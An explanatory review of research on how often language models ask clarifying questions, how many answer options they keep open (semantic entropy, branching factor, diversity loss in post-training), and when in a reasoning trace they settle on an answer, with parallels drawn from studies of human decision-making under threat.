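The 2025 study used real conversations from Bing Chat logs and WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models. The assistants clarified in 2% of turns and the users in 6%, and users wrote 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the assistants. These ratios may make the assistants look worse than they were, because users and assistants have different jobs. For example, "Can you make it longer?" counts as a user's follow-up, although it is a new instruction. In a third dataset, people played the assistant,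 and they also clarified in only 2% of turns. The tasks differed, so this comparison isn't fair either, but a 2% rate alone doesn't show that a model asks too little.

How often a model asks questions matters less than whether it asks when it needs to. Shaikh and colleagues built the RIFTS benchmark from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a model to predict from the request alone whether the user's next message would be a follow-up, a correction or a clarification, and kept clear cases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, asked the appropriate kind of question in 2.22% of the cases that called for one. When no question was called for, they correctly didn't ask one 96.09% of the time.

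It is debatable whether some of those missing questions were needed. "What causes tailbone pain?" is among the requests that supposedly need clarification, though a list of common causes would be a reasonable answer. The forecasts also reflect how users reacted to older OpenAI models. But the benchmark includes pasted code with no instructions, and a model that answers without asking has to guess what the user wants.

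### When agents lack information

More recent studies remove information from a task on purpose, so they know what the agent should be asking about. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, three models each worked through 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks with a tool for asking the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
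|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

The differences in how often the models asked are too large to be sampling error, but they can't show which model asked best, because not every missing instruction matters. The study's tasks come from *LHAW*, which distinguishes missing information that causes failure from information an agent can do without. An agent that asked in every session would waste some of its user's time.

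*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether agents ask about what matters. Its 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, leave out some facts that would change the best plan and other, similarly worded facts that would not. Four frontier models produced unworkable first plans on 58 to 98% of tasks when information was missing, compared with 5 to 28% when they had all of it. The models' questions uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of those that didn't, so they were only slightly better targeted than if the models had ignored relevance.

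Asking more questions doesn't necessarily fix this. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which examined 700 underspecified software tasks, warns that extra questions can bring in irrelevant or unusable information that cancels out what the agent gains. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to clarify either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

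Li and colleagues instead train a model with a reward for useful questions. They take a frozen reference model and compare the probability it gives the correct answer with and without the user's response:

gain = log p(answer | query, response) − log p(answer | query)

If the response raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.10. If the question is vague and the response leaves the probability at 0.2, the gain is zero. A second reward depends on whether the query was ambiguous, so the model also learns when not to ask. Question rate alone would count the useful question and the vague one equally.

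The harness, the program that supplies an agent's tools and manages its work, could also affect how often a model asks questions. *AM-Bench* (2026) has a complete version of each of its 48 tasks and six versions with ambiguous or missing information, and runs them with different combinations of model and harness. This design can separate a model's own tendency to ask from the harness's effect.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 user sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company, it asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

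Anthropic suggests that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, meaning that it asks more when it has more reason to be unsure. It also notes that Claude may ask at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code plans before it acts, could affect the rate. Stopping to ask doesn't always mean that a model is unsure, since it can be confident that two designs would both work and still leave the choice to the user. When Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping, 35% of stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 12% to request passwords or other access, 11% to get approval, and only 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

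### Uncertainty and its rivals

The Claude Code figures are the best evidence here that questions are a sign of uncertainty, but they compare different tasks. Complex tasks involve more decisions to ask about, and users may word them differently. Such tasks could therefore lead to more questions even if the model's uncertainty had no effect.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, used a judge model to look for passages in reasoning traces where the model asks a question and then answers it. They compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models on the same 8,262 problems and adjusted for trace length. DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to write such a passage, and QwQ-32B was 45.9 points more likely than its chat counterpart. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, so the difference between them comes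 from later training.

Self-questioning is therefore largely a trained habit. Kim and colleagues produced it in a small model by rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. It also depends on the task, since DeepSeek-R1 asked itself more questions on harder problems. Self-questioning does not necessarily mean that a model is struggling. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models acknowledge uncertainty and correct themselves more than chat models do, but that other behaviors are more closely associated with correct answers.

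Habit is also the simplest explanation for the gap between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was probably uncertain at least once in 100 underspecified sessions, but its training probably left it inclined to proceed without asking. Anthropic, by contrast, says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. If one model asks more often than another, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is less certain.

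Instructions can change the rate just as much. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where appropriate, its follow-ups in emotional support rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of messages, compared with 27.9% for humans. Agreement with people about where to ask rose from 0.12 to 0.26, so the added questions were not simply random. For clarifications, agreement was slightly worse than chance. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) gives stricter instructions to customer service chatbots that gather information for the company running them. One prompt requires a particular follow-up question, and another says, "Do NOT ask any questions or provide guidance." Under either prompt, the question rate results from the instruction and can't be used to infer the model's state.

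Closing offers may also serve to prolong the conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say that a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". A developer can evidently reduce such phrasing without making the model more certain of its answers. A researcher who counted these offers as questions might have seen the question rate fall that month and wrongly concluded that the model had become more confident.

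It is harder to establish whether anyone wanted longer conversations. OpenAI writes that "less time in the product is a sign it worked", but its training may not have rewarded that aim. Offers of help could also have spread because raters found them polite. In UltraFeedback, the preferred answers had fewer questions, which is evidence against the idea that preference training always rewards a model for keeping people talking.

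To separate uncertainty from these other explanations, a researcher could give one model the same ambiguous request many times under the same instructions, then use a forced-answer test just before the point where some runs ask a question. If the runs that ask are the ones without a settled preference, the questions track uncertainty, and the researcher could then check whether the number of answers still open predicts whether the model asks. If closing offers are only a habit, they should show no such pattern.

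## How many options a model keeps open

To test whether a model produces questions because several answers are still open, a researcher first has to count those answers. One measure of this option breadth is the number of distinct alternatives named in a single response. Another is the number of distinct answers across many runs of the same prompt, which estimates the range of answers the model could have given. One can rise while the other falls.

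Suppose two models each answer the question about storing photographs three times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | a drive, the cloud or an album | a drive |
| Run 2 | a drive, the cloud or an album | the cloud |
| Run 3 | a drive, the cloud or an album | an album |
| Options within each response | 3 | 1 |
| Distinct responses across runs | 1 | 3 |

Model A gives the same list on every run, while Model B's recommendation changes each time. Someone who saw only one response from each would probably think Model B was more decided.

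Researchers who study people usually have to measure breadth within a single text, because they can't have a politician give a speech many times from the same starting point. Rerunning a language model is easy, so most research on models measures breadth across samples.

### Merging answers that mean the same

Researchers merge answers that mean the same thing before counting options. For example, "Put them in the cloud" and "Upload them to a cloud service" count as one option. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the usual method, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it step by step. A separate model compares each new answer with the existing groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.

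The rule counts two answers as the same option only if each entails the other. "Upload them to Google Photos" entails "Upload them to a cloud service", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these count as two options. That makes sense if the user is choosing a company, but less so if the user is choosing between the cloud and a hard drive.

The rule works poorly on long texts. Two stories that differ only in the color of a coat don't entail each other, so they count as distinct. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) instead has a language model judge whether two texts are similar, with a prompt that sets how strict to be. But if story 1 resembles story 2, and story 2 resembles story 3, the method puts all three in one group, even when stories 1 and 3 have little in common.

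*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes another solution, Kernel Language Entropy, which does not sort answers into groups. It grades how similar each pair of answers is and calculates the spread from those grades, so two answers can count as related without counting as the same. However, the result no longer corresponds to a list of options that a person could read and check.

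### The effective number of options

A plain count gives the same weight to an option that appears in half of the runs and one that appears once in a hundred. The effective number of options corrects for this by using the probability pᵢ of each option:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

N = exp(H)

H is the Shannon entropy, and N is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. With four options at 0.25 each, H is log 4, or about 1.386, and N is 4. With probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, H is 0.138 + 3 × 0.150, or about 0.588, and N is about 1.8. There are still four options, but the model's choice is slightly less uncertain than an even choice between two.

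When the options are groups of answers with the same meaning, H is the semantic entropy. Researchers who can't see a model's probabilities use each group's share of the samples instead.

That substitute is usually too low, because a small sample misses rare options. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, examined samples of ten, a common choice. Suppose the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common, the third is one-third as likely, and so on. If there are more than four meanings, a sample of ten will miss at least one on average.

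Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happened to catch. One of their corrections, applied to k meanings found in n samples, is

S = kn / (n − f₁)

where f₁ is the number of meanings that turned up only once. If ten samples contain five meanings and three of those appear once, S is 50/7, or about 7. Many one-off answers are a sign that further sampling would find more. The formula fails when all ten answers differ, since it then divides by zero, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with an estimate based on graded similarity.

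The corrected entropy was closer than the uncorrected entropy to a reference value from 100 samples in all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 1.68 to 0.80. Two of the estimates of how many meanings a model could produce also worked well for detecting wrong answers, outranking all but one of the other methods that need only the text.

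High entropy can also be a good sign. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) samples ten candidates for each step of a task, merges them by meaning and uses the entropy as a measure of creativity. High entropy may therefore indicate error or originality, depending on how many good answers the task has.

### Branching along a response

The branching factor applies the effective number to tokens. If every possible response is a path through a tree that forks at each token, the branching factor is the average number of ways it forks. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, calculate it from the total entropy H of responses that are N tokens long:

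B = exp(H / N)

A tree that forks two ways at each of ten tokens has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, endings. So a model has a branching factor of 2 if its ten-token responses are as unpredictable as a choice among 1,024 equally likely options.

Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 responses per prompt, mainly with Llama models, on tasks that ranged from exam questions to stories. Base models had branching factors roughly two to five times those of their post-trained versions. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where post-training could lower the branching factor from 12 to 1.2.

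Post-trained models may keep fewer options open because post-training teaches them stock openings, such as "Sure", that leave few ways to continue. To test this, Yang and colleagues had a base model write most of a response, but let a small post-trained model supply a word wherever no word was clearly the most likely under the base model. This lowered the base model's branching factor too. Some of the narrow paths that post-trained models follow may therefore already exist in the base model, which takes them less often.

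The branching factor also tends to fall as a response goes on, but this is weak evidence that the model has settled on an answer. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters and there was nothing to decide. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. Much of the decline seems to come from the text limiting what can come next. For example, few words can follow "Upload them to a".

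The average also doesn't show where the choices are. A tree that forks two ways at each of two tokens has four endings and a branching factor of 2, and so does a two-token tree that forks four ways at the first token and leaves nothing open after it. The measure doesn't merge branches that mean the same thing, so "Sure" and "Certainly" count as two. Comparisons between model families are also unreliable, because each family divides text into tokens differently.

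The branching factor predicts how much a model's accuracy varies between samples only when the models being compared are similar in size. Yang and colleagues call it a strong predictor, but two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 had the same branching factor of 1.23 and differed in how much their accuracy varied. With one answer per question, the standard deviation of accuracy was 27.10 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 14.34 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

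Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They cut off the smaller model's responses after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled new continuations. Accuracy fell substantially, which they take as a sign that the model had committed to its original path. But a new continuation sampled under the same settings comes from the same distribution as the original one, so average accuracy should not change. The drop probably has some other cause, such as how they chose the responses or settings.

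### The size of the answer space

Tokens are very different from options such as a drive or an album. In *Generation Space Size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) define a model's generation space as the set of outputs with different meanings that it could produce for a prompt. Nobody can list that set for a request like "Write an email", but it is often clear which of two prompts allows more answers. For example, "Name a land animal" has more correct answers than "What is the fastest land animal?"

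Yu and colleagues built 9,300 such pairs and tested which metrics gave the higher value to the prompt with more possible answers, a comparison that guessing would get right half the time. They used ten responses per prompt from each of five small post-trained models.

| Metric | What it measures | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore, from the text | how far apart the responses are in meaning, according to a separate model | 65% | 59–75% |
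| EigenScore, from activations | the same, using the model's own activations averaged over layers and tokens | 64% | 59–72% |
| Lexical similarity | how alike the responses are (less alike means a larger space) | 59% | 52–67% |
| Semantic entropy | spread across groups with the same meaning | 52% | 48–58% |
| Perplexity | how improbable the chosen tokens were | 50% | 40–60% |

EigenScore represents each response as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then takes the logarithm of the determinant of the lists' covariance matrix. This value is larger when the responses differ in many directions. Yu and colleagues also tried the original version of EigenScore, which uses only the last layer and last token, but it did little better than guessing.

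Semantic entropy probably did badly because the texts were long. Under the entailment rule, ten poems about the moon have ten different meanings, and so do ten long texts about anything else, so the metric can't show which prompt is more open. It was designed for short factual answers, where merging answers with the same meaning works better.

Even the best metric ranked about a third of the pairs wrongly, but some of those mistakes may belong to the models. Yu and colleagues write the size of a model's space as

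|G_model| = |G_true| + ε

where G_true is the set of correct outputs and ε is the model's error. Their test assumes that ε is small. A model that wrote the same stock poem for every request would have a tiny space whatever the prompt, and a metric that detected this would lose marks for being accurate.

Yu and colleagues found that, in all five models, the text-based EigenScore was higher for the RIFTS prompts that called for clarification than for those that didn't. It was also higher for ambiguous prompts where at least one of ten responses contained a clarifying question. This fits the idea that models ask questions when more answers are open, but the study compared different prompts, not runs of the same one. The finding may also be partly circular, since a batch that mixes questions with answers is more varied than a batch of answers alone.

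### What post-training removes

Post-training can narrow a model's output by removing mistakes, which is useful, or by removing good alternatives. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated these two effects in 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3, each with about 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and analyzed only the final answers, not the reasoning traces.

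One of the measures, the Vendi Score, estimates how many distinct outputs a set contains, taking into account how similar they are. It is 1 if all 16 outputs are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. It fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 after full post-training, and to 1.3 on school mathematics problems. The wording stayed as varied or became more varied, so counting different phrasings would not have revealed the drop.

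When the models lost diversity depended on their training data. The Think version, which writes out its reasoning, learned from examples written by only two other models. The Instruct version, which answers directly, learned from a broader mix. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity in meaning.

| Version | Training on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
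|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average, but they got only 50 to 61% of the school mathematics problems right, compared with 93% for Think. Yang and colleagues likewise found that no single stage was responsible for the reduction in branching factor in the earlier OLMo 2. Training on examples reduced it most in the 7-billion-parameter model, while DPO reduced it most in the 13-billion-parameter one.

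Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs only, to see how much of the loss came from removing mistakes. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all the missing variety had been errors. In mathematics, 57 to 64% remained, and on a test of following detailed instructions, 83% did. Creative writing has no answer key, but a judge model preferred the post-trained models' stories over 97% of the time, even though the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

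This loss of variety persists but can be partly reversed. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without a reasoning trace, accuracy dropped on hard tasks and variety did not return. They conclude that nothing done while the model runs can fix the problem by itself, which is a somewhat broader claim than this one test supports. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, raising the temperature from 1 to 3, which makes improbable words more likely, increased lexical diversity from 0.184 to 0.349 but reduced a quality score from 0.114 to 0.084. Further training can also restore some variety. The Instruct version started from the already narrowed Think version, and training it on broader examples recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety.

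Post-training can reduce a model's choices at each token yet increase the total entropy of its responses by making them longer. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) measured both the branching factor and the total entropy of whole responses. When Gemma-3-12B wrote stories, post-training reduced its branching factor from 8.68 to 2.16 but increased its total entropy by 29%, because the stories got longer. The paper's figures imply that the average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120. On the same task, Llama-3.1-8B lost 64% of its total entropy.

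A longer story can have higher total entropy even if the plot is always the same, because it has more places to vary a detail, so total entropy doesn't count options. Cheng and colleagues found that entropy per token predicted differences in meaning much better after post-training. But at the same length and entropy per token, the post-trained models' outputs were on average less diverse.

Post-training may also move options from separate responses into one. Yang and colleagues cite Thom Lake and others, who found that post-trained models gather information into longer, more standardized responses. In the photograph example, training would turn something like Model B into something like Model A. Each response would then have more breadth, and the user might see more options than before, even though breadth across samples had fallen.

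### Integrative complexity and decisions under threat

Political psychologists have measured breadth within a text since the 1970s, mainly with integrative complexity, a score for how a person reasons regardless of what they conclude. UBC's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research*, a page about psychologist Peter Suedfeld's work, divides it into differentiation (seeing several dimensions of an issue) and integration (seeing how they connect).

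The scale runs from 1 to 7. According to *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (2009), a text with neither differentiation nor integration scores 1, and a text with differentiation but no integration scores 3. "The cloud is the only sensible place for photographs" would score 1. "The cloud is more convenient, but a drive is more private" would score about 3. A higher score requires a connection between the two points, such as "The more private the pictures are, the less that convenience is worth."

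Integrative complexity is related to option breadth but is not the same thing. For example, a reply that ranks ten cloud services by price names ten options but compares them on only one dimension, while a reply that weighs a single service for cost, privacy and ease of use covers three dimensions.

The measure is relevant here because psychologists use it to study states. *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance* uses "integrative complexity" for the state and "conceptual complexity" for the matching trait. Saddam Hussein's scores rose and fell with how well his invasion of Kuwait was going. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), a review of more than 30 years of research, makes the same distinction. But a public statement is also meant to influence its audience, so a lower score could reflect a change in message rather than in thinking.

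The type of text also affects the score. Tetlock (1984) explains in a study of US senators that psychologists developed the scoring rules for open-ended test answers and later applied them to letters, diaries and speeches. A leader's diary entry and speech from the same day might score differently.

Scoring takes skill. Eichhorn, who worked in Suedfeld's laboratory, wrote instructions that encourage trainee scorers to practice in groups but require them to take the test alone. The laboratory then analyzes the reliability of their scores, but not their validity. Kannan Ambili (2014) points out in *Automated Scoring of Integrative Complexity Using Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing* that manual scoring is also slow and expensive.

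Programs can do the scoring faster, but their validity must be tested separately. *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* warns against using such programs without this testing, and reports tests of one called AutoIC. In one test, AutoIC distinguished 14 classic works of philosophy from political texts and writing by ordinary people. The result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because philosophers also differ from other writers in vocabulary and sentence length.

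The clearest evidence that a state can narrow the options people consider comes from an experiment on behavior, not text. In a study the psychologist Giora Keinan published in 1987, 101 students solved decision problems, with no time limit, on a computer that recorded how they went through the alternatives. Some faced a threat they could control, some faced one they couldn't, and others faced none.

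Students under threat were more likely to answer before they had considered every alternative, and they went through the alternatives less systematically. Whether they could control the threat made no difference. There was no deadline, so a simple shortage of time can't explain these effects. The way students scanned the alternatives was also correlated with whether they got the answer right.

The link looks weaker outside the laboratory. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, surveyed executives from 263 manufacturing companies about decisions to open or expand plants, to test the theory that people process information most carefully under moderate stress. Of four measures of careful processing, only the number of alternatives considered followed this pattern, and only weakly. Questionnaires are less precise than a computer that records each choice, so Tait's result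 doesn't refute Keinan's. But it suggests that the number of options an executive considered was a poor indicator of that executive's stress.

### From few options to a narrowed state

Keinan knew which students were under threat, but a researcher who has only a model's output must infer a narrowed state from few options. As with the word counts in the Federalist Papers, this inference works only if few options are much more likely under one explanation than under the other.

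Suppose a model's answers to a mathematics problem all agree in 95% of batches when the model is in a narrowed state and in 90% when it is not. Seeing them agree then multiplies the odds of a narrowed state by only 95/90, or about 1.06. If the figures for a story were 40% and 10%, seeing the same plot throughout a batch would multiply the odds by 4. These percentages are invented, but Olmo 3's Vendi Score of 1.3 on school mathematics shows how common near-identical answers can be on tasks with one solution.

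The task therefore needs to have several good answers. To allow for training, a model's breadth should be compared with its own usual breadth on that task. A count of final answers also leaves out alternatives that the model tests and rejects in its reasoning trace.

Another limitation of breadth across samples is that it gives one number per prompt, so it can't show whether one run was narrower than another. To compare runs of the same prompt, a researcher has to keep the text of each run up to some point, sample many continuations from there and count the distinct answers they reach.

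A small number of options also doesn't show whether the remaining one is right. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a generation space of one, just like a model that always gives the right answer. Karouzos and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than the single best guess for every model, because the answers tended to converge on the misconception.

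Yang and colleagues came closest to running Keinan's experiment on models. They gave models a task and a partial plan, then either a message that things were going as expected, news that ruined part of the plan, or random noise. The branching factor was higher after the bad news than after the expected message, so the number of options a model keeps open can change with its circumstances even when its training stays the same. The effect was smaller in heavily post-trained models. But random noise also raised the branching factor, so the increase may come only from unfamiliar text and not from a search for new plans.

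## When a model settles on an answer

Option breadth measures how many answers a model still has open. Commitment timing is the point in a response after which the preferred answer no longer changes. One way to look for that point is to find the textual commitment, the first place where the text states the choice. Another is to repeat the forced-answer test at successive cut points, such as after 100 tokens of reasoning, then after 200. The two methods often disagree because a model can favor an answer long before writing it down.

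### Commitment time, answer onset and lead

Zhang and colleagues define both times exactly for yes-or-no questions, using δ, the log-odds of "yes" over "no". Let δₜ be its value after t tokens, aₜ the answer it favors at that point, and a* the answer the model eventually writes. Answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the answer from the text:

τ_onset = min{t : the first t tokens contain a readable answer}

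Commitment time is the earliest token before onset at which the model favors a* by a margin of at least γ and never again favors the other answer:

τ_commit = min{t < τ_onset : aₜ = a*, |δₜ| ≥ γ, and aₛ = a* for every s from t up to τ_onset}

The lead is the number of tokens between them:

L = τ_onset − τ_commit

Suppose a user asks whether one external drive is enough to keep two thousand photographs safe, and the model writes a 1,000-token reasoning trace. A researcher tests the trace every 100 tokens, with γ set to 2, and gets the following readings, which are invented for this example.

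| Tokens kept | δ | Probability of "no" | Favored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 40% | yes |
| 100 | 1.1 | 25% | yes |
| 200 | −2.3 | 91% | no |
| 300 | 0.6 | 35% | yes |
| 400 | −2.4 | 92% | no |
| 500 | −2.9 | 95% | no |
| 600 | −3.5 | 97% | no |
| 700 | −4.1 | 98% | no |

At token 800 the trace reads, "So no, a single drive isn't enough." Onset is therefore 800, commitment time is 400 and the lead is 400 tokens. The strong "no" at 200 doesn't count, because the model went back to "yes" at 300. Since the cuts are 100 tokens apart, the last change could have come anywhere between 300 and 400. With the threshold γ at 3, commitment time would move to 600 and the lead would halve, even though the model's behavior would be the same.

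Letting the model continue from each cut doesn't show when it settled on an answer if it always picks the most probable next token, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment. From any cut, such a model reproduces the rest of its original text, so it reaches the same answer whether or not it settled on that answer early. Measuring the probabilities of the two answers at the cut avoids this problem.

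### Short leads in a fixed template

In most runs, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no". In another version, they asked whether one sum was larger than another. They later repeated the experiment with tighter control of the output format.

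| Version of the task | Average onset (tokens) | Average lead | Average lead in the stricter repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd, original wording | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, new wording and line labels | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, answering "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Which sum is larger | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The lead was positive in every version and stayed positive when the researchers raised γ to 8. Its size is much less certain, because it shrank by more than half in the stricter repeat. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating any particular number of tokens as a property of the model.

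The template also reveals the answer before the verdict. The word "even" comes only a few tokens before "yes", so a lead of three or four tokens may mean only that the model had just written "even". In the original wording the median lead was 10 tokens, which reaches back roughly to the line with the total, and the total is enough to tell whether the answer is yes. These runs therefore show a preference before the formal verdict, but often only after the text already contains the information that determines the answer.

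The comparison task is better evidence of early settling. When the model answered correctly, its verdict came after about 37 tokens and the median lead was 36, so it favored its eventual answer almost from the first token, before it had written any sums. This is plausible because it is often easy to see at a glance which pair is larger, but rarely whether four numbers add up to an even total.

### Longer reasoning in an agent

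*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the forced-answer test to traces much longer than the five-line template, which leaves little room for deliberation. The agent, the open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, sees a text map of a small maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. It reasons, then moves one cell left, right, up or down. The researchers studied 1,276 decisions, with a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning each. They cut each trace at up to 80 points, usually 20 tokens apart. At each cut, they added fixed wording that called for an answer and compared the probabilities of the four moves. They defined commitment as the earliest cut after which the most probable move never changed, regardless of how probable that move was.

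In the median trace, the agent committed to a move 49% of the way through. Before committing, it changed its preferred move six times on average. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter.

The agent settled on an answer later in longer traces. The median settling point was 0.32 of the way through the trace for the shortest quarter of traces and 0.60 for the longest quarter, so at least some of the extra text in longer traces came before the agent settled.

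To find where the text states the choice, Okcu and colleagues had a model label each sentence by its function. They looked for the first concluding or answering sentence that named the eventual move, provided no later sentence named a different one. They found such a sentence in 753 decisions. In all but one of these (99.87%), the preference had settled before the text stated the choice, by a median of 523 tokens.

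The near-perfect figure is partly due to that definition. Suppose a model writes "I'll go right" at the midpoint of a trace and then adds, "Going up would hit a wall." The early statement no longer counts, and the textual commitment moves to a later sentence, if there is one. The median lead of 523 tokens is also nearly the same as the median of 524 tokens that remained after commitment across all 1,276 decisions, which suggests that most of the qualifying sentences came close to the end. A looser definition would probably give a shorter lead and more exceptions.

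### What the visible text can date

A stated choice marks the latest point at which the model could have formed its preference. The maze agent had nearly always settled by the time it wrote a conclusion that it stuck to, but the conclusion didn't show whether it had settled 50 or 1,000 tokens earlier. In 41% of the decisions, the agent wrote no such conclusion, so the text couldn't be used to estimate when it had settled.

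The first mention of an option is an even poorer guide to when the model settles, because it usually comes too early. The first mention of any move as a candidate came a median of 30% of the way through, well before the typical commitment, and only 37% of decisions had settled by then.

The types of sentence in a trace give some indication of when the agent settled on an answer. Before commitment, 68% of the agent's sentences described the map, compared with 29% afterwards. Sentences that worked towards a solution rose from 25% to 45%. To see whether ordinary progress through a trace could explain these changes, Okcu and colleagues placed the commitment point at positions taken from other traces of similar length. Both changes were larger than in this comparison. Concluding sentences rose from 1% to 12%, but no more than in the comparison. A shift from describing the problem to working on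 it was therefore a better sign that the preference had just settled than concluding sentences were, even though those sound most like decisions. These figures are averages over about a thousand decisions, so they can't be used to locate the commitment point precisely in a single trace.

Using probes, Boppana and colleagues found that a model can keep deliberating in its trace after it has settled on an answer. So when a model continues to weigh two answers in its trace, that is not good evidence that it still favors them equally.

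### Whether early settling predicts error

People under threat tend to answer before considering every alternative, as Keinan's students did. A model that settles on an answer before examining the evidence might go wrong in the same way. But a model can also settle early because the question is easy, and then it will usually be right. A simple comparison could therefore show early answers to be either more or less accurate than late ones.

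In Zhang and colleagues' comparison task, the model settled on correct answers earlier, with an average lead of 32.9 tokens, compared with 18.6 for wrong answers that met the definition of commitment. Its preference also switched an average of 5.5 times before a wrong answer and 0.7 times before a correct one. Only eight wrong answers met the definition, so the difference is suggestive at most.

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) argue that some failures do involve early commitment. They studied 23 combinations of model and benchmark, some of which used only part of a benchmark that had been split by difficulty. For each response, they measured how uncertain the model was about its next token over the first 128 tokens, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048. They trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the final answer would be wrong.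 If one of these early windows predicted failure better than the whole response, they classed the failures as "committed" and called the best window the commitment point. If the whole response predicted failure best, they classed the failures as "persistent uncertainty".

They found 14 committed cases and nine persistent ones, and report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23. That count overstates the evidence, because all 14 committed cases had to agree. A case is classed as committed when an early window beats the whole trace, which is also what the prediction says will happen. The other six successes came from the nine persistent cases. Picking the best of several early windows also gives the early part of the trace more chances to win by luck. The pooled advantage of the early windows was only 0.013 in PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a classifier picks out failures.

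The theory also implies that a model which commits early to a wrong answer will repeat it across samples, so agreement between samples should predict failure poorly. Thoria and colleagues tested this on graduate-level science questions with three models, one of them from the committed class. In all three, agreement across 15 responses predicted failure much better than the uncertainty measurements did, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against 0.42. Their commitment point may be useful for catching errors, but it doesn't show when any one response settled, because it is a single position for a whole set of questions and is calculated without looking at which answer the model favored.

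Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, tracked which answer a model favored as it reasoned. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images as well as text, multiple-choice questions about pictures. For each question it got wrong, they scored the options after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its reasoning. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint and stayed ahead.

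That figure is hard to interpret because Pan and colleagues measured only wrong answers. If half of the correct answers had settled by the midpoint, early settling would be a mild sign that an answer is right. In the mazes, about half of all decisions had settled by then. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a third is not obviously a high proportion.

An answer that has settled in this sense can still change. Pan and colleagues left the written reasoning unchanged and, for the final answer only, shifted some of the model's attention from that text to the relevant parts of the image. Depending on the benchmark, this corrected 7 to 18% of the model's wrong answers and made 1 to 3% of its right answers wrong. The model had evidently kept to some wrong answers partly because it relied heavily on its own text when answering.

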